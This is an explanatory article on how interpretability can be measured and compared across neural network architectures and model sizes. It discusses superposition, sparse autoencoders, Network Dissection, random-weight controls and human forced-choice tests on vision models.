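# Comparing interpretability across neural network architectures and model scales

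## What it can mean to call one model more interpretable than another

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on many numbers, called weights, which a training procedure adjusts until the program does well on its training examples. Engineers write the training procedure but not the computation it produces, which nobody can read the way a programmer reads source code. Interpretability is the field of machine learning that tries to explain what such programs do in terms people can follow. Mechanistic interpretability is the part of the field that examines their internal computations.

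Researchers regularly compare how easy networks are to understand. Some hold that older image classifiers are easier to understand than newer ones, and others that small language models are easier than large ones. If such rankings were reliable, an engineer might choose a somewhat weaker system because people can check it. But the two networks being compared often have different kinds of parts, or differ in size by a factor of a thousand, and ranking them requires a measure that applies to both.

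### The parts of a network

The most familiar part is the neuron. It adds up its inputs, each multiplied by a weight, and passes the sum through a simple function, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. The result is the neuron's activation. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, studied the image classifier InceptionV1, also known as GoogLeNet, and found neurons that respond to curved lines with a radius of about 60 pixels. Each prefers curves at one angle, and together they cover the full circle. (An image network applies the same neuron at every position in the picture. Researchers call the resulting map of activations a channel and usually treat it as one thing.)

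Most current language models are transformers. They read text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and alternate layers of neurons with attention heads. At each token, a head gives every earlier token a weight and brings forward information from each in proportion to its weight. If a text mentions "Marie Curie" and later has "Marie" again, one well-known kind of head attends to the token that followed the first "Marie", which makes "Curie" more likely as the next word. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes heads as mainly moving information between positions and the layers of neurons as mainly transforming it.

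A state-space model, such as Mamba, does not look back at earlier tokens. It carries the past in a state of fixed size and updates that state with every token. In simplified form, one channel of such a model computes

h(t) = a(t) · h(t−1) + b(t) · x(t),

where x(t) is the channel's input at token t, h(t) is what it holds in memory, and a(t), between 0 and 1, sets how much of the old content survives. A channel could keep track of an open quotation this way: a(t) would stay near 1 until the closing mark and then drop to nearly 0.

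In a mixture-of-experts model, a router sends each token to a few of many small sub-networks, called experts. The design is meant to save computation by not running neurons that the text doesn't need, such as those for German when the text is French. Trained experts may or may not divide their work this way.

Any of these parts can be the unit of a study, meaning the part that a researcher explains and scores.

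### Features, superposition and circuits

Researchers hope to find features in a network's units. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as a curve at a given angle or a floppy ear. A monosemantic unit responds to one feature, but many units are polysemantic and respond to several. Olah and colleagues describe a neuron in InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs, and they found no subtle quality that all three share. Such neurons make connections hard to interpret. If a neuron that responds to five features feeds another that responds to five, the single weight between them covers 25 possible pairs of features.

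The leading explanation is superposition, the storage of more features than a layer has neurons. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) produced it in a tiny network with five features and only two dimensions to represent them. When the features occurred in nearly every input, the network represented only the two most important, each in its own dimension. When each feature was absent from 80% of inputs, it represented four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it represented all five, with their directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

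A space of n dimensions has only n directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions that are almost at right angles grows exponentially with n. A network can therefore give each feature its own direction, spread across many neurons, even when there are more features than neurons. These features interfere with one another, because an active feature also registers faintly as others that are absent. Rare features seldom occur together, so the interference stays tolerable.

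A feature is often a direction rather than a neuron, and some layers have no neurons in the relevant sense. A model represents a word as a list of numbers. If one applied an invertible linear transformation to every such list and reversed it in the next set of weights, the model would behave identically, but each position in the list would mean something different. Elhage and colleagues therefore use the word "neuron" only for layers where something, usually an activation function applied to each number separately, singles out the individual positions.

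To recover features from superposition, researchers train a sparse autoencoder, a small second network that rewrites a layer's activations as a few active entries from a large dictionary of learned features. In its basic form it turns an activation vector *a* into a longer vector *f* with no negative entries, rebuilds an approximation *â* from *f*, and learns by minimising

‖a − â‖² + λ · (sum of the entries of f).

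The first term rewards accuracy, and the second, weighted by an adjustable λ, keeps most entries at zero. A researcher applying this method to the layer with the cat-and-car neuron would hope to get one entry for cat faces and another for car fronts. They have to choose the dictionary size, because nobody knows beforehand how many features a layer holds.

A circuit is the set of units and connections that is enough to produce one behaviour. Olah and colleagues traced how InceptionV1 detects a car by combining features for wheels and windows, and a dog's head by combining features for eyes, snout, fur and tongue.

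### Interpretable to whom, and for what

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, count a system as interpretable if its workings can be presented "in understandable terms to a human". By this definition, interpretability depends on the person and their situation. A doctor at a bedside has minutes to understand an explanation, while a scientist with a large data set may have days. An expert may prefer a bigger model that confirms familiar facts to a smaller, more opaque one. People also divide explanations into different units, or "cognitive chunks". A clinician who groups autism and ADHD together as developmental disorders needs one chunk where a layperson needs two.

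Lipton (2016) argues in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* that the word "interpretability" refers to several distinct properties. A model may be transparent because a person can step through the whole calculation, because each part has an intuitive meaning, or because the behaviour of the training procedure is well understood. A model that is opaque in all these respects may still come with useful explanations after the fact. A model can therefore have some of these properties and lack others. A linear model with enough inputs, or a deep enough decision tree, can be harder to follow than a compact neural network, even though linear models have a reputation for being readable and neural networks for being black boxes.

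Even the simplest of these notions, being able to step through the calculation, can refer to a single decision or to the whole model. Lipton points out that the number of nodes in a decision tree can grow much faster than the length of the path that any one case takes through it. A huge tree with short paths is therefore easy to follow for a single decision but not as a whole. The same distinction applies to a mixture-of-experts model, which holds many experts but runs only a few of them on each token.

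Interpretability is a relation among a model, a method of explanation, an observer and a purpose. The method matters as much as the other terms. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) compared nine vision models in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* and found that people predicted the behavior of the same units better from natural images than from synthetic ones. Saying only that model A is more interpretable than model B is like saying that Lyon is nearer than Turin, which may well be true once someone says nearer to what. Any claim about interpretability should at least meet Lipton's demand that it fix a specific definition.

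### What a common scale needs

Two models may not be comparable even when the observer and purpose are fixed. Doshi-Velez and Kim ask how to compare a model that uses few features with one that uses few prototypes (stored typical cases). A prototype may hold far more information than a feature, so the counts do not show which model is more interpretable. The same problem arises when comparing neurons with attention heads.

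A usable scale has to put the same question to both models. If a study asks which images excite a neuron and which earlier word an attention head looks at, it has two scores for two different tasks. The forced-choice test avoids this. A person sees what excites a unit and must then pick which of two new inputs also excites it, and the question makes sense for anything that has an activation. (Some measures drop units altogether and ask how hard a whole behaviour is to explain.)

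The scale also needs a known chance level, the score obtained without any understanding of the unit. Guessing gives 50% with two options and 10% with ten, so a score of 80% means different things in the two cases. One common correction subtracts the chance level from the score and divides by the difference between a perfect score and the chance level, which gives (0.8 − 0.5)/0.5 = 0.60 for the two-way test and (0.8 − 0.1)/0.9 ≈ 0.78 for the ten-way test.

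How a researcher samples units can change the result as much as the models do. Suppose a network has 100 units in an early layer, of which people understand 90%, and 900 in a late layer, of which they understand 60%. A researcher who draws units at random from the whole network will report that people understand about 63%, while one who first draws a layer at random and then a unit within it will report about 75%. This example is realistic because convolutional networks, the standard design for images, tend to have more units in later layers, and Elhage and colleagues note that the later layers of InceptionV1 are also more polysemantic. Zimmermann and colleagues drew the layer first. Either method is defensible if it is used for both models.

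### Averages against totals

The remaining choice is how to combine the scores of single units into one score for the model, and a seemingly minor difference in this rule can reverse a ranking. Suppose researchers understand 80% of model A's 1,000 units and 95% of model B's 100,000 units. B ranks higher by the share of units understood, but A ranks higher by the number left unexplained, which is 200 for A and 5,000 for B. Researchers would have to understand 99.8% of B's units to leave only 200 unexplained.

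Which figure matters depends on the purpose. A scientist who wants to learn how networks recognise objects may prefer B for its 95,000 understood units. A safety auditor is more concerned with the units that remain unexplained, because any of them could contribute to a harmful mechanism, and 5,000 such units are worse than 200. Elhage and colleagues want to enumerate *all* the features of a model, because only then could anyone argue that a certain harmful mechanism is absent. They leave open how much of a model one understands when a given percentage of its neurons is interpretable, and measuring that percentage more precisely cannot settle the question.

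Someone who wants to follow a circuit will combine the scores in another way, since every unit along the chain has to make sense. If understanding one unit is independent of understanding the next, the probability of understanding all ten units in a chain is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, in model A and 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, in model B. B, the larger model, loses this advantage if it needs a long enough chain for the same behaviour. With 44 units, its probability is slightly lower than A's with ten.

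These comparisons also assume that units in the two models are equivalent. One neuron in B may do more or less than one neuron in A, in which case neither the percentages nor the remainders are comparable.

### What to expect from larger models

Zimmermann and colleagues give two reasons why it was reasonable, before much had been measured, to expect larger models to be easier to understand. First, a larger model has more units, so it could give each feature its own unit and avoid superposition. Second, vision models trained on more data make decisions more like people's, in that they tend to err on the same images, which suggests that they rely on properties people also use.

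Elhage and colleagues considered several definitions of "feature", and the one they had in mind as they wrote was a property to which a sufficiently large network will reliably dedicate a neuron. That makes the hopeful view of scale, that larger networks have room to represent features separately, nearly true by definition. They still treated the matter as open, asking whether superposition should vanish with scale, remain a constant fraction of the represented features, or increase.

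Later work on toy models favours the less hopeful answers, at least for language. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) trained small networks to reproduce inputs made of many features through a layer of only m dimensions. Under weak superposition, the network represents only the most frequent features, without overlap. Under strong superposition, it represents all of them, with overlaps. The average squared overlap between two feature directions then falls as 1/m, so doubling the width halves the interference but does not end the superposition. They also found that four families of open language models were in the strong regime, which is unsurprising because a model must represent more than fifty thousand tokens in at most a few thousand dimensions.

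In *Emergent phases of superposition*, Guo, Liu and Gore (2026) studied a similar toy model at increasing widths. Some features get no appreciable representation until the model reaches a critical width, above which every feature is represented. This critical width grows roughly in proportion to the number of features active at once. In this model, then, extra width first increases the number of features represented and later separates them more cleanly.

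It is unclear how far this carries over to real language models. The review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) notes that the 1/m argument assumes feature directions are spread about evenly through the space, and that the check on real language models counts tokens as the basic features. Tokens are convenient because they can be listed, but whether abstract concepts behave the same way is unknown. The toy models also keep the set of features fixed as the width grows, whereas a larger language model usually trains on more text and may well represent more features as a result.

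A model may also learn concepts that are foreign to people. Barez and colleagues define a concept as a reusable piece of information that need not have any natural human description. Elhage and colleagues also allow for such concepts, and give the example of AlphaFold, a system that predicts protein structures and might use a chemical regularity that no chemist has named. If such concepts become more common with scale, a larger model could give every feature its own neuron and still be hard for people to understand.

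One conjecture puts the hopeful and the gloomy expectation on a single curve. It appears to have first been published on 1 November 2019 in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (evhub, 2019), a post by the researcher Evan Hubinger on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research. The post describes the thinking of Chris Olah, who then led an interpretability team at OpenAI. Olah later recalled drawing the curve for a talk in about 2017.

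According to *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, very simple models such as linear regression are easy to interpret. Somewhat stronger models are hard to interpret because they lack the capacity to express the concepts they need and use confused substitutes instead. This range became known as the valley of confused abstractions. Stronger models still have crisper concepts, and Olah's example was that InceptionV1 is more interpretable than AlexNet, an earlier image classifier. Around human-level performance, interpretability falls again because the concepts stay crisp but become alien. Olah explained in a comment that by "alien" he meant abstractions that are very useful to anyone who masters them but take more and more effort to master.

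Hubinger suspected that the curve's final decline came from assuming a human reader, and that with AI-assisted overseers interpretability might keep rising or level off. On this view, the shape of the curve depends partly on the observer. In a review under the post, Daniel Filan objected to the rising stretch, arguing that a system may use concepts that are easy to understand and still be hard to decipher, as human brains are for neuroscientists.

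Olah has since asked people not to take the graph too seriously. In a comment on a later post, *Is the “Valley of Confused Abstractions” real?*, he called it a vague intuition, though he still saw some pattern behind it. He had found that a network with no hidden layer that classifies handwritten digits is easy to understand, one with a single hidden layer is very hard, and networks then get gradually easier up to AlexNet and InceptionV1. He described these observations as neither rigorous nor systematic, and suggested explanations other than confused concepts: the weaker models may have memorised an easy data set, the later ones may have less superposition, or the whole pattern may be peculiar to vision.

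Neel Nanda, another interpretability researcher, leaned towards the last of these. In an exchange quoted in the same post, Nanda said that tiny image models are hard to interpret but one-layer transformers are easier than large ones, so for language models the curve may never dip and recover. A commenter then suggested that the vertical axis might stand for the total amount of capability people can explain rather than the share. On that reading, a one-layer transformer scores low because it does very little, even though people can explain nearly all of it. The total could keep rising with scale while the share fell towards zero, and Nanda's observation would not be evidence against the curve.

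## Choosing the units and matching the models

Olah ranked InceptionV1 above AlexNet from experience. In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) ranked these two image classifiers and two others by counting, and they also tested how much the result depends on what is counted.

### Neurons scored against labelled images

Their unit is the channel. To test whether a channel responds to something people have a word for, they assembled a large set of images with each region labelled. The labels cover 584 kinds of object, 468 scenes, 234 parts of objects, 47 textures, 32 materials and 11 colours.

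For each unit, the procedure finds the activation level that the unit exceeds at only 0.5% of all positions, and marks the regions where it exceeds that level. It then compares these regions with the ones labelled as, say, lamps, and computes

IoU = (area in both) / (area in either),

adding up the areas over the whole data set. IoU stands for "intersection over union". A unit counts as a detector of its best-matching concept if the IoU is above 0.04, which is a low bar. If a unit's regions and the lamps each cover 1,000 pixels, an overlap of 77 pixels is enough. Bau and colleagues report that other thresholds change the counts but not the order of the networks.

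A layer's score is the number of different concepts its units detect, so ten lamp detectors count as one. In the last convolutional layer, ResNet scored highest, followed by VGG, GoogLeNet (InceptionV1) and AlexNet. This agrees with Olah's impression.

The count favours layers with many units, however. The last convolutional layer has 2,048 channels in ResNet-152 and 256 in AlexNet, so ResNet has eight times as many chances to match a concept. Width can't be the whole explanation, since GoogLeNet has more channels than VGG in its late layers and still scores lower, but it does matter. When Bau and colleagues tripled AlexNet's last convolutional layer to 768 channels and simplified the layers after it, the network detected many more concepts, though its accuracy was 0.5 percentage points lower. Widening the layer further, to 1,024 or 2,048 channels, added few new concepts. Whether the 768-channel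 network is more interpretable depends on whether we compare total concepts or concepts per unit. If the total had hypothetically risen from 60 concepts to 100, the number per hundred units would have fallen from 23 to 13.

The count also depends on which concepts have labels, because a unit that responds to a recognisable pattern scores nothing if that pattern has no label. Bau and colleagues checked this by asking human raters to judge labels for AlexNet units that people had already managed to interpret. In the last layer, raters accepted 71% of the program's labels and 91% of labels written by people. In the first layer, where units respond to simple colours and textures, they accepted only 37% of the program's labels but 82% of the human ones. The label set covers 584 objects but only 47 textures, so a network that relies on textures will probably rank below one that relies on objects,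 even if people understand both equally well. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) argue on these grounds in *Capability ≠ Interpretability* that the method confuses matching a labelled concept with being interpretable.

They also object to using neurons as units, and the strongest evidence for this objection comes from an experiment in *Network Dissection* itself. At each position in the image, AlexNet's last convolutional layer produces a list of 256 numbers, f(x). Bau and colleagues multiplied this list by a random rotation matrix Q, so that each new "unit" was a mixture of all the old ones. If the next layer reverses the rotation, the network's answers do not change. Yet the rotated units detected 80% fewer concepts, and the count fell gradually as the rotation increased.

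This result is strong evidence against some researchers' earlier view that a random direction in a layer is as easy to interpret as a neuron. It also complicates comparisons between networks, because two networks that compute the same function can differ fivefold in score. A low score may mean that a network represents few recognisable concepts, or only that its concepts do not line up with its neurons.

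Batch normalisation, a common training technique that rescales the activations of each layer, may have had this effect in AlexNet. With the same architecture and data, the network reached 50.5% accuracy with batch normalisation and 50.0% without it, but the version with it had far fewer detectors. Bau and colleagues suspect that the rescaling lets the network rotate its axes freely during training. If they are right, the network could have lost most of its detectors and still represent the same concepts.

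### Learned features as a common unit

A sparse autoencoder avoids the problem of rotation. Suppose its dictionary reconstructs the activations *a* from a few active entries *f*. Applying the same rotation to the activations and to the dictionary's directions leaves *f*, the reconstruction error and the sparsity penalty unchanged. The best dictionary for the original network, once rotated, is therefore the best dictionary for the rotated network, and it contains the same learned features.

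The method also works on any network with layers that produce vectors, and researchers have applied it to transformers, image classifiers and Mamba. A researcher picks a layer, runs many inputs through the model, and records the layer's activation vector at every token or image patch. The researcher then trains the autoencoder on these vectors alone. After training, each entry in the dictionary has an activation on every input, so the researcher can look up the inputs that activate it most and test it just like a neuron. Colin and colleagues chose learned features as the units for their study of how well people understand six vision models.

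The drawback is that the score now depends on the dictionary as well as the model.

Comparing models with sparse autoencoders requires choosing a dictionary size for each model. In *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, Zhang and Wang (2026) describe the problems with dictionaries that are too small or too large. If a layer represents 10,000 concepts and the dictionary has 4,000 entries, it must leave concepts out or put several into one entry. If it has 40,000, some entries will be duplicates or will never activate. Researchers usually make the dictionary a fixed multiple of the layer's width. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) used a multiple of 32, which gave 73,728 entries for the language model Gemma-2-2B and 131,072 for the larger Llama-3-8B. Using the same multiple treats the two models alike only if the number of concepts grows in proportion to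 width, which is an assumption. Giving both models the same number of entries assumes instead that they represent equally many concepts.

Sparsity, or how few entries may be active at once, is just as hard to equalise. In the basic autoencoder, the weight λ on the sparsity penalty controls it, but the same λ has different effects in different models. If one model's activations are twice as large, the squared reconstruction error is four times as large while the penalty only doubles, so λ is in effect half as strong. A note on training methods in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread recommends first rescaling the activations so that their average length is the square root of the layer's width. Another solution is a TopK autoencoder, which keeps a fixed number of entries, such as the 64 largest, and sets the rest to zero. This makes the number of active entries equal, but a larger model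 may well need more of them to represent the same sentence.

The dictionary also fails to reconstruct part of the activation. The usual measure of reconstruction quality is explained variance, which is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for one no better than always guessing the average. A dictionary with an explained variance of 0.85 leaves 15% of the variance outside its learned features, and scores for those features don't account for it. If the unexplained share is larger in one model than in the other, the comparison covers less of that model.

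An autoencoder can reconstruct activations well without finding the right features. Korznikov and colleagues made artificial activations by adding up a few of 3,200 known features in a 100-dimensional space, with some features much more common than others. They trained four kinds of autoencoder with the correct dictionary size and sparsity. All four reached an explained variance of about 0.71, but the TopK autoencoder recovered 43% of the true features, while the other three recovered only 7–9%, nearly all from among the most frequent features.

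Finally, the features vary from one training run to the next. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained dictionaries with about 131,000 entries on one layer of Llama 3 8B. The runs differed only in their random starting weights, yet they shared just 30% of their features. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 dictionaries on one layer of GPT-2. They call a feature stable if a close match appears in at least 95% of the other runs, and unstable if one appears in at most 5%. About 52% of the features were stable and 10% unstable. The stable features accounted for most of the reconstruction, while the unstable ones more often responded to superficial patterns such as fragments of words.

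Gerasimov and colleagues found that the most stable kind of autoencoder explained less variance than a less stable alternative. With about 62 active entries, the basic autoencoder had 81% stable features and an explained variance of 0.83, compared with 52% and 0.89 for a TopK autoencoder with 64 active entries. More training reduced the share of unstable features, but it levelled off at about 8% even after ten billion tokens.

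When comparing models, whether the average score recurs matters more than whether individual features do. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026), which studies how deleting some of a model's weights changes its learned features, provides some encouraging evidence. Fewer than 4% of features had a unique close match in a second training run, but as more weights were deleted, this rate changed in almost the same way for each pair of runs. An average may therefore be reproducible even when the features behind it are not. It is still safest to train several dictionaries for each model and trust only differences between models that exceed the spread between dictionaries.

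An average can also mislead because it gives every learned feature the same weight. Zhang and Wang examined hundreds of dictionaries, each with thousands of features, and found that the ten most frequently active features typically account for 7.8% of the total activation on an input, and for more than 30% in some dictionaries. The features that contribute most were also harder to interpret than the rest, and a random sample of a hundred features will probably miss them.

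### What a network with random weights scores

These difficulties would matter less if the scores at least reflected what a model has learned. We can test this by scoring a network that has learned nothing. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) did so with Pythia language models ranging from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared the trained models with three kinds of random network. The first had the weights from before training. The second had fresh random weights with the same mean and variance as the trained ones. The third was like the second but kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent each token when it enters the model. As a further control, they fed the trained model fresh random noise in place of each token's embedding, so the same token had a different vector each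 time it occurred.

They trained a separate sparse autoencoder for each layer they studied and sampled 100 learned features from each. A language model, the explainer, wrote a description of each feature from the texts that activated it most strongly. A language model then used the description to judge whether the highlighted tokens in a text were the ones that activated the feature. The score is the probability that this model rates a correct example above an incorrect one, so chance is 0.5.

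In the model with 6.9 billion parameters, the scores of the trained and random networks overlapped throughout the layers, while the noise control stayed near chance. In the smallest model, the random networks scored relatively poorly. This fits with earlier work by Anthropic researchers, who found in 2023 that they could use such scores to distinguish a trained one-layer transformer from a random one.

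The examples that Heap and colleagues print strongly suggest why a random network can have interpretable features. In the untrained 6.9-billion-parameter model, the top examples for one learned feature all contain the word "trainers", and those for another all contain "papers". Every occurrence of "trainers" enters the network as the same vector, and a random layer still maps similar vectors to similar outputs. If the input is x = Dz, where z has only a few nonzero entries and the columns of D are feature directions, then multiplying by any weight matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z. The directions change, but the same few features are active, so a dictionary can find them. In the noise control, a word has no consistent vector, so there are no such features to find.

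Critics of the paper made a similar point. In the online discussion *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, one commenter argued that features tied to a single token are the easiest to explain, so random networks full of them score well. The commenter also quoted the Anthropic test, in which the random model's dictionary had many single-token features and the researchers could make little sense of the others. Another reply blamed the evaluation method rather than the autoencoders.

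Heap and colleagues and their critics disagree less than it may seem. Heap and colleagues also found a difference between trained and random models when they measured how widely each feature's activation is spread over different tokens. In trained models the spread grew with depth, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract things, while in random models the features stayed tied to one or a few tokens. The critics are right that the trained features are richer, but the standard score does not reflect this, which is a serious problem for anyone who uses it to rank models.

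Gerasimov and colleagues repeated the control with GPT-2 in 2026. Features from a random network could again get high explanation scores, but few reappeared when the researchers retrained the dictionary. Unlike the explanation score, stability therefore distinguishes a trained network from a random one.

Korznikov and colleagues randomized the dictionary instead. They gave each entry a random starting direction and kept its cosine similarity to that direction at 0.8 or higher throughout training. In a space of 2,304 dimensions, the probability that any of the 73,728 entries could reach a given direction is less than 10⁻³¹⁵. Descriptions of features from this dictionary still scored 0.88, compared with 0.90 for a normal dictionary, on a test where guessing scores 0.5.

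Another kind of randomness lowered the scores more. Randomly fixing the patterns that activate each entry left only about 30% of the features with scores above 0.7. Normal dictionaries also explained more variance than the random ones in every comparison. The scores are therefore sensitive to some kinds of randomness, but a high score is weak evidence that the dictionary has found the model's own features.

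The "logit lens" raises a similar problem. It applies a language model's final output step to a vector from an intermediate layer, which shows what the model would predict if it stopped there. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) reports that this works reasonably well for GPT-2 but badly for several other model families. In BLOOM and a small OPT model, the top prediction in more than half the layers was often just the current token. Someone comparing these models with the logit lens might conclude that GPT-2 is more interpretable, when the lens only suits it better. The tuned lens corrects for this by learning a separate transformation for each layer, fitted to the model's own final predictions. In tests on Pythia and one larger model, its readings predicted the next token better than those of the logit lens and varied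 less from one model to another.

At least one method passes the test with random weights. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) presents a method that reads features from a transformer's own dimensions, without a dictionary, and reports the following scores (0.5 is chance). The last two columns are calculated from its figures.

| Model | Random weights | Trained | Difference | Share of possible gain |
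|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5-4B | 0.608 | 0.801 | 0.193 | 49% |
| Gemma 3-4B | 0.603 | 0.763 | 0.160 | 40% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.679 | 0.844 | 0.165 | 51% |

All three models score much higher when trained than with random weights. The random baseline differs between models, and the paper attributes Mistral's higher baseline to its smaller vocabulary. Mistral ranks first by raw score, but Qwen ranks first once the baseline is subtracted. Dividing that difference by the largest possible gain, as in the usual correction for guessing, puts Mistral narrowly ahead again. With only one random network per model, these data are not enough to determine whether Mistral or Qwen is more interpretable, though Gemma ranks last by all three measures.

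### Matching the models

Even with a perfect measure of interpretability, researchers would still have to choose which models to compare. Two models usually differ in many ways at once, and matching them on one property lets others vary.

Most studies match models by their number of parameters. This is roughly fair for two dense models, which use every parameter on every token. With a mixture-of-experts model, one has to decide whether to count all the parameters or only those used on each token. Suppose such a model has 40 billion parameters and uses 5 billion of them on each token. A dense model with 5 billion parameters does about the same amount of computation per token but has far less room to store what it learns. A dense model with 40 billion has the same room but does about eight times the computation. If the mixture-of-experts model is more interpretable than the small dense model,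 the cause could be its experts or the extra room it has to keep features apart.

Researchers can instead match models by training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts its training text. This suits an engineer who needs a certain level of performance and wants the most understandable model that reaches it. But a small model trained for a long time can have the same loss as a large one trained briefly, so matched models can still differ in size and amount of training data. Losses are also comparable only when both models predict the same text, divided into the same tokens. And two models with the same loss may be good at different things.

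Training data can matter as much as architecture, and the training task matters too. Bau and colleagues found that AlexNet detected more concepts when it learned to classify places than when it learned to classify objects, perhaps because recognising a kitchen requires recognising several of the things in it. An AlexNet trained to colour black-and-white pictures had almost no colour detectors, as would be expected of a network that never received colour images as input. Colin and colleagues match most of their models by size, but some of these learned from labelled images, some from images with captions, and some from images alone, so differences between them may come from training rather than architecture.

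Researchers must also decide which layers to compare. The twelfth layer is the last one in some models and an early one in others, so researchers often match layers by relative depth, such as the layer halfway through each model. Korznikov and colleagues tested the same kind of dictionary on layers 12 and 19 of Gemma-2-2B, which has 26 layers. One test measured how well a single learned feature can identify a concept, such as the topic of a news article, and the score rose from 0.72 in layer 12 to 0.81 in layer 19. Another measured how well the features can be used to change a single fact, such as the country a city is in, without changing others, and the score fell from 0.72 to 0.51. A study that compared layer 12 of one model with a layer comparable to layer 19 in another could therefore find a difference in either direction, depending on the test.

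Relative depth does not fully solve this, because the halfway layers of two models may do different jobs. Some language models use the same table to turn tokens into vectors at the start and vectors into tokens at the end, while others use two tables. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, found that features with a semantic role follow a U-shaped pattern across the layers in models with one table, but a different pattern in models with two. Comparing the profile of scores across all layers is therefore safer than comparing single layers.

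The type of layer also matters. In a transformer, each block adds its output to a running sum called the residual stream. Researchers can train a dictionary on this stream, on the output of a layer of neurons, or on the output of the attention heads. The stream holds the combined output of all earlier blocks, while the other two hold only what one part contributes. State-space models have no attention heads but usually have a residual stream, so the stream is the natural place to compare architectures. The match is still imperfect because the same position in the stream may follow quite different operations in the two models.

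For questions about size, a model family such as Pythia removes many of these problems, because its models share a basic design and were trained on the same text. Belrose and colleagues note that GPT-NeoX-20B has the same architecture, data and code as Pythia, which extends the range upwards. Pythia's untrained weights are public, so a researcher can also run the random control at every size. However, the larger models in a family also predict text better, so an apparent effect of size may be an effect of better performance. A researcher could compare the finished small model with an earlier checkpoint of the large one that has the same loss, but that checkpoint will have been trained on less text.

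A well-matched family does not remove the effect of the dictionary either. Heap and colleagues found that explanation scores rose with model size in the Pythia family, but the scores of the random networks rose too. Every dictionary was 64 times as wide as its layer, so larger models also had larger dictionaries. Heap and colleagues suspect that features in a larger dictionary can be more specific and so easier to describe. Without the random networks, one could easily have taken the rise in scores as evidence that larger language models are more interpretable.

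## Testing people on single neurons

Heap and colleagues used language models for both the explaining and the judging. A more direct approach is to show people what activates a unit and then test what they have learned about it. Most such comparisons use vision models, probably in part because people can take in a page of photographs much faster than a page of text.

### The forced-choice test

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) introduced the standard version of this test in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*. They wanted to know whether feature visualisations help people understand a unit. A feature visualisation is a synthetic image that a program makes by starting from random noise and changing the pixels step by step to increase the unit's activation.

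The units were channels of InceptionV1, and the photographs came from ImageNet, a large collection sorted into 1,000 categories. For each channel, Borowski and colleagues ran 50,000 photographs through the network and averaged the channel's activation over all positions in the picture, which gave one number per photograph. They ranked the photographs by this number and used only those at the top and bottom.

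In each trial, the right side of the screen shows nine reference images that strongly excite the channel, and the left side shows nine from among those that excite it least. Two new photographs, the query images, appear in the middle, one of each kind. The participant has to pick the one that strongly excites the channel, and random guessing is right 50% of the time. Suppose the images on the right show wheels, plates and clock faces, those on the left show fences and bookshelves, and the queries are a coin and a ladder. A participant who suspects that the channel responds to round things will pick the coin.

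Ten people familiar with convolutional networks took the test on 45 channels. They chose correctly in 92% of trials with natural reference images and in 82% with synthetic ones, even though Borowski and colleagues had included the natural images only as a baseline. Without reference images, accuracy was close to 50%, so the two queries alone were not enough to identify the answer.

A second experiment, with 23 people, found no significant difference between experts and lay participants. (The researchers told the lay participants that they were looking at the "favorite images" of a computer program.) The number of reference images mattered much more than expertise. People scored 73% with a single exciting photograph and 91% with nine exciting and nine non-exciting ones.

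Borowski and colleagues chose extreme images so that people would do as well as possible, and they regard these scores as an upper bound on how much the reference images help. In the first experiment, they also picked nine of the 45 channels by hand because these looked especially interpretable, but people did only slightly better on them than on randomly drawn channels. Either most channels in InceptionV1 are about as easy to understand as the best ones, or the test is too easy to show the difference. The researchers were often surprised that participants had found the right image, and did not know how they had managed it, which suggests the second explanation.

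### Nine vision models

Zimmermann and colleagues used the same test in the study that has shaped the debate about scale. Their nine models range from GoogLeNet (InceptionV1), with 6.8 million parameters, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million. They chose the models to differ in several other properties too.

| Models | What the comparison varies |
|---|---|
| GoogLeNet, ResNet-50, WideResNet-50, DenseNet-201 | Depth and width of convolutional networks |
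| ViT-B, ConvNeXt-B | Attention between image patches, or convolution |
| ResNet-50 and CLIP ResNet-50; ViT-B and CLIP ViT-B | About 1 million ImageNet images, or 400 million images with captions |
| ResNet-50 and Robust ResNet-50 | Ordinary or adversarial training |

Adversarial training exposes a network to images with small changes chosen to make it err, so that it learns to ignore such changes.

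The researchers tested 84 randomly chosen units from each model. In most of the convolutional networks, they drew the units from convolution and normalisation layers and from the outputs of whole blocks. In GoogLeNet, they used only the last layers of each block, and in the two vision transformers (ViTs), only the layers of neurons.

Crowd workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk took the test. Each completed 40 trials, mixed with a few that had an obvious answer, and each unit received 30 responses for each kind of reference image. More than 1,900 people gave 133,310 responses on 767 units. The results use only the 76,000 responses that passed the quality checks, which excluded people who rushed, failed the obvious trials or kept clicking on the same position. About 10,600 of the rejected responses failed only because the worker had already taken part.

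With natural reference images, people scored about 80% on every model. Neither larger models nor larger training sets led to higher scores, and people scored lower on ConvNeXt and the ViT than on GoogLeNet, which was almost a decade old. The nine models' accuracy on ImageNet ranged from about 60% to 85%, but the more accurate models were no easier to understand. Scores were also no higher for models with more units or for models whose decisions were more like people's, though both had been reasons for optimism about larger models.

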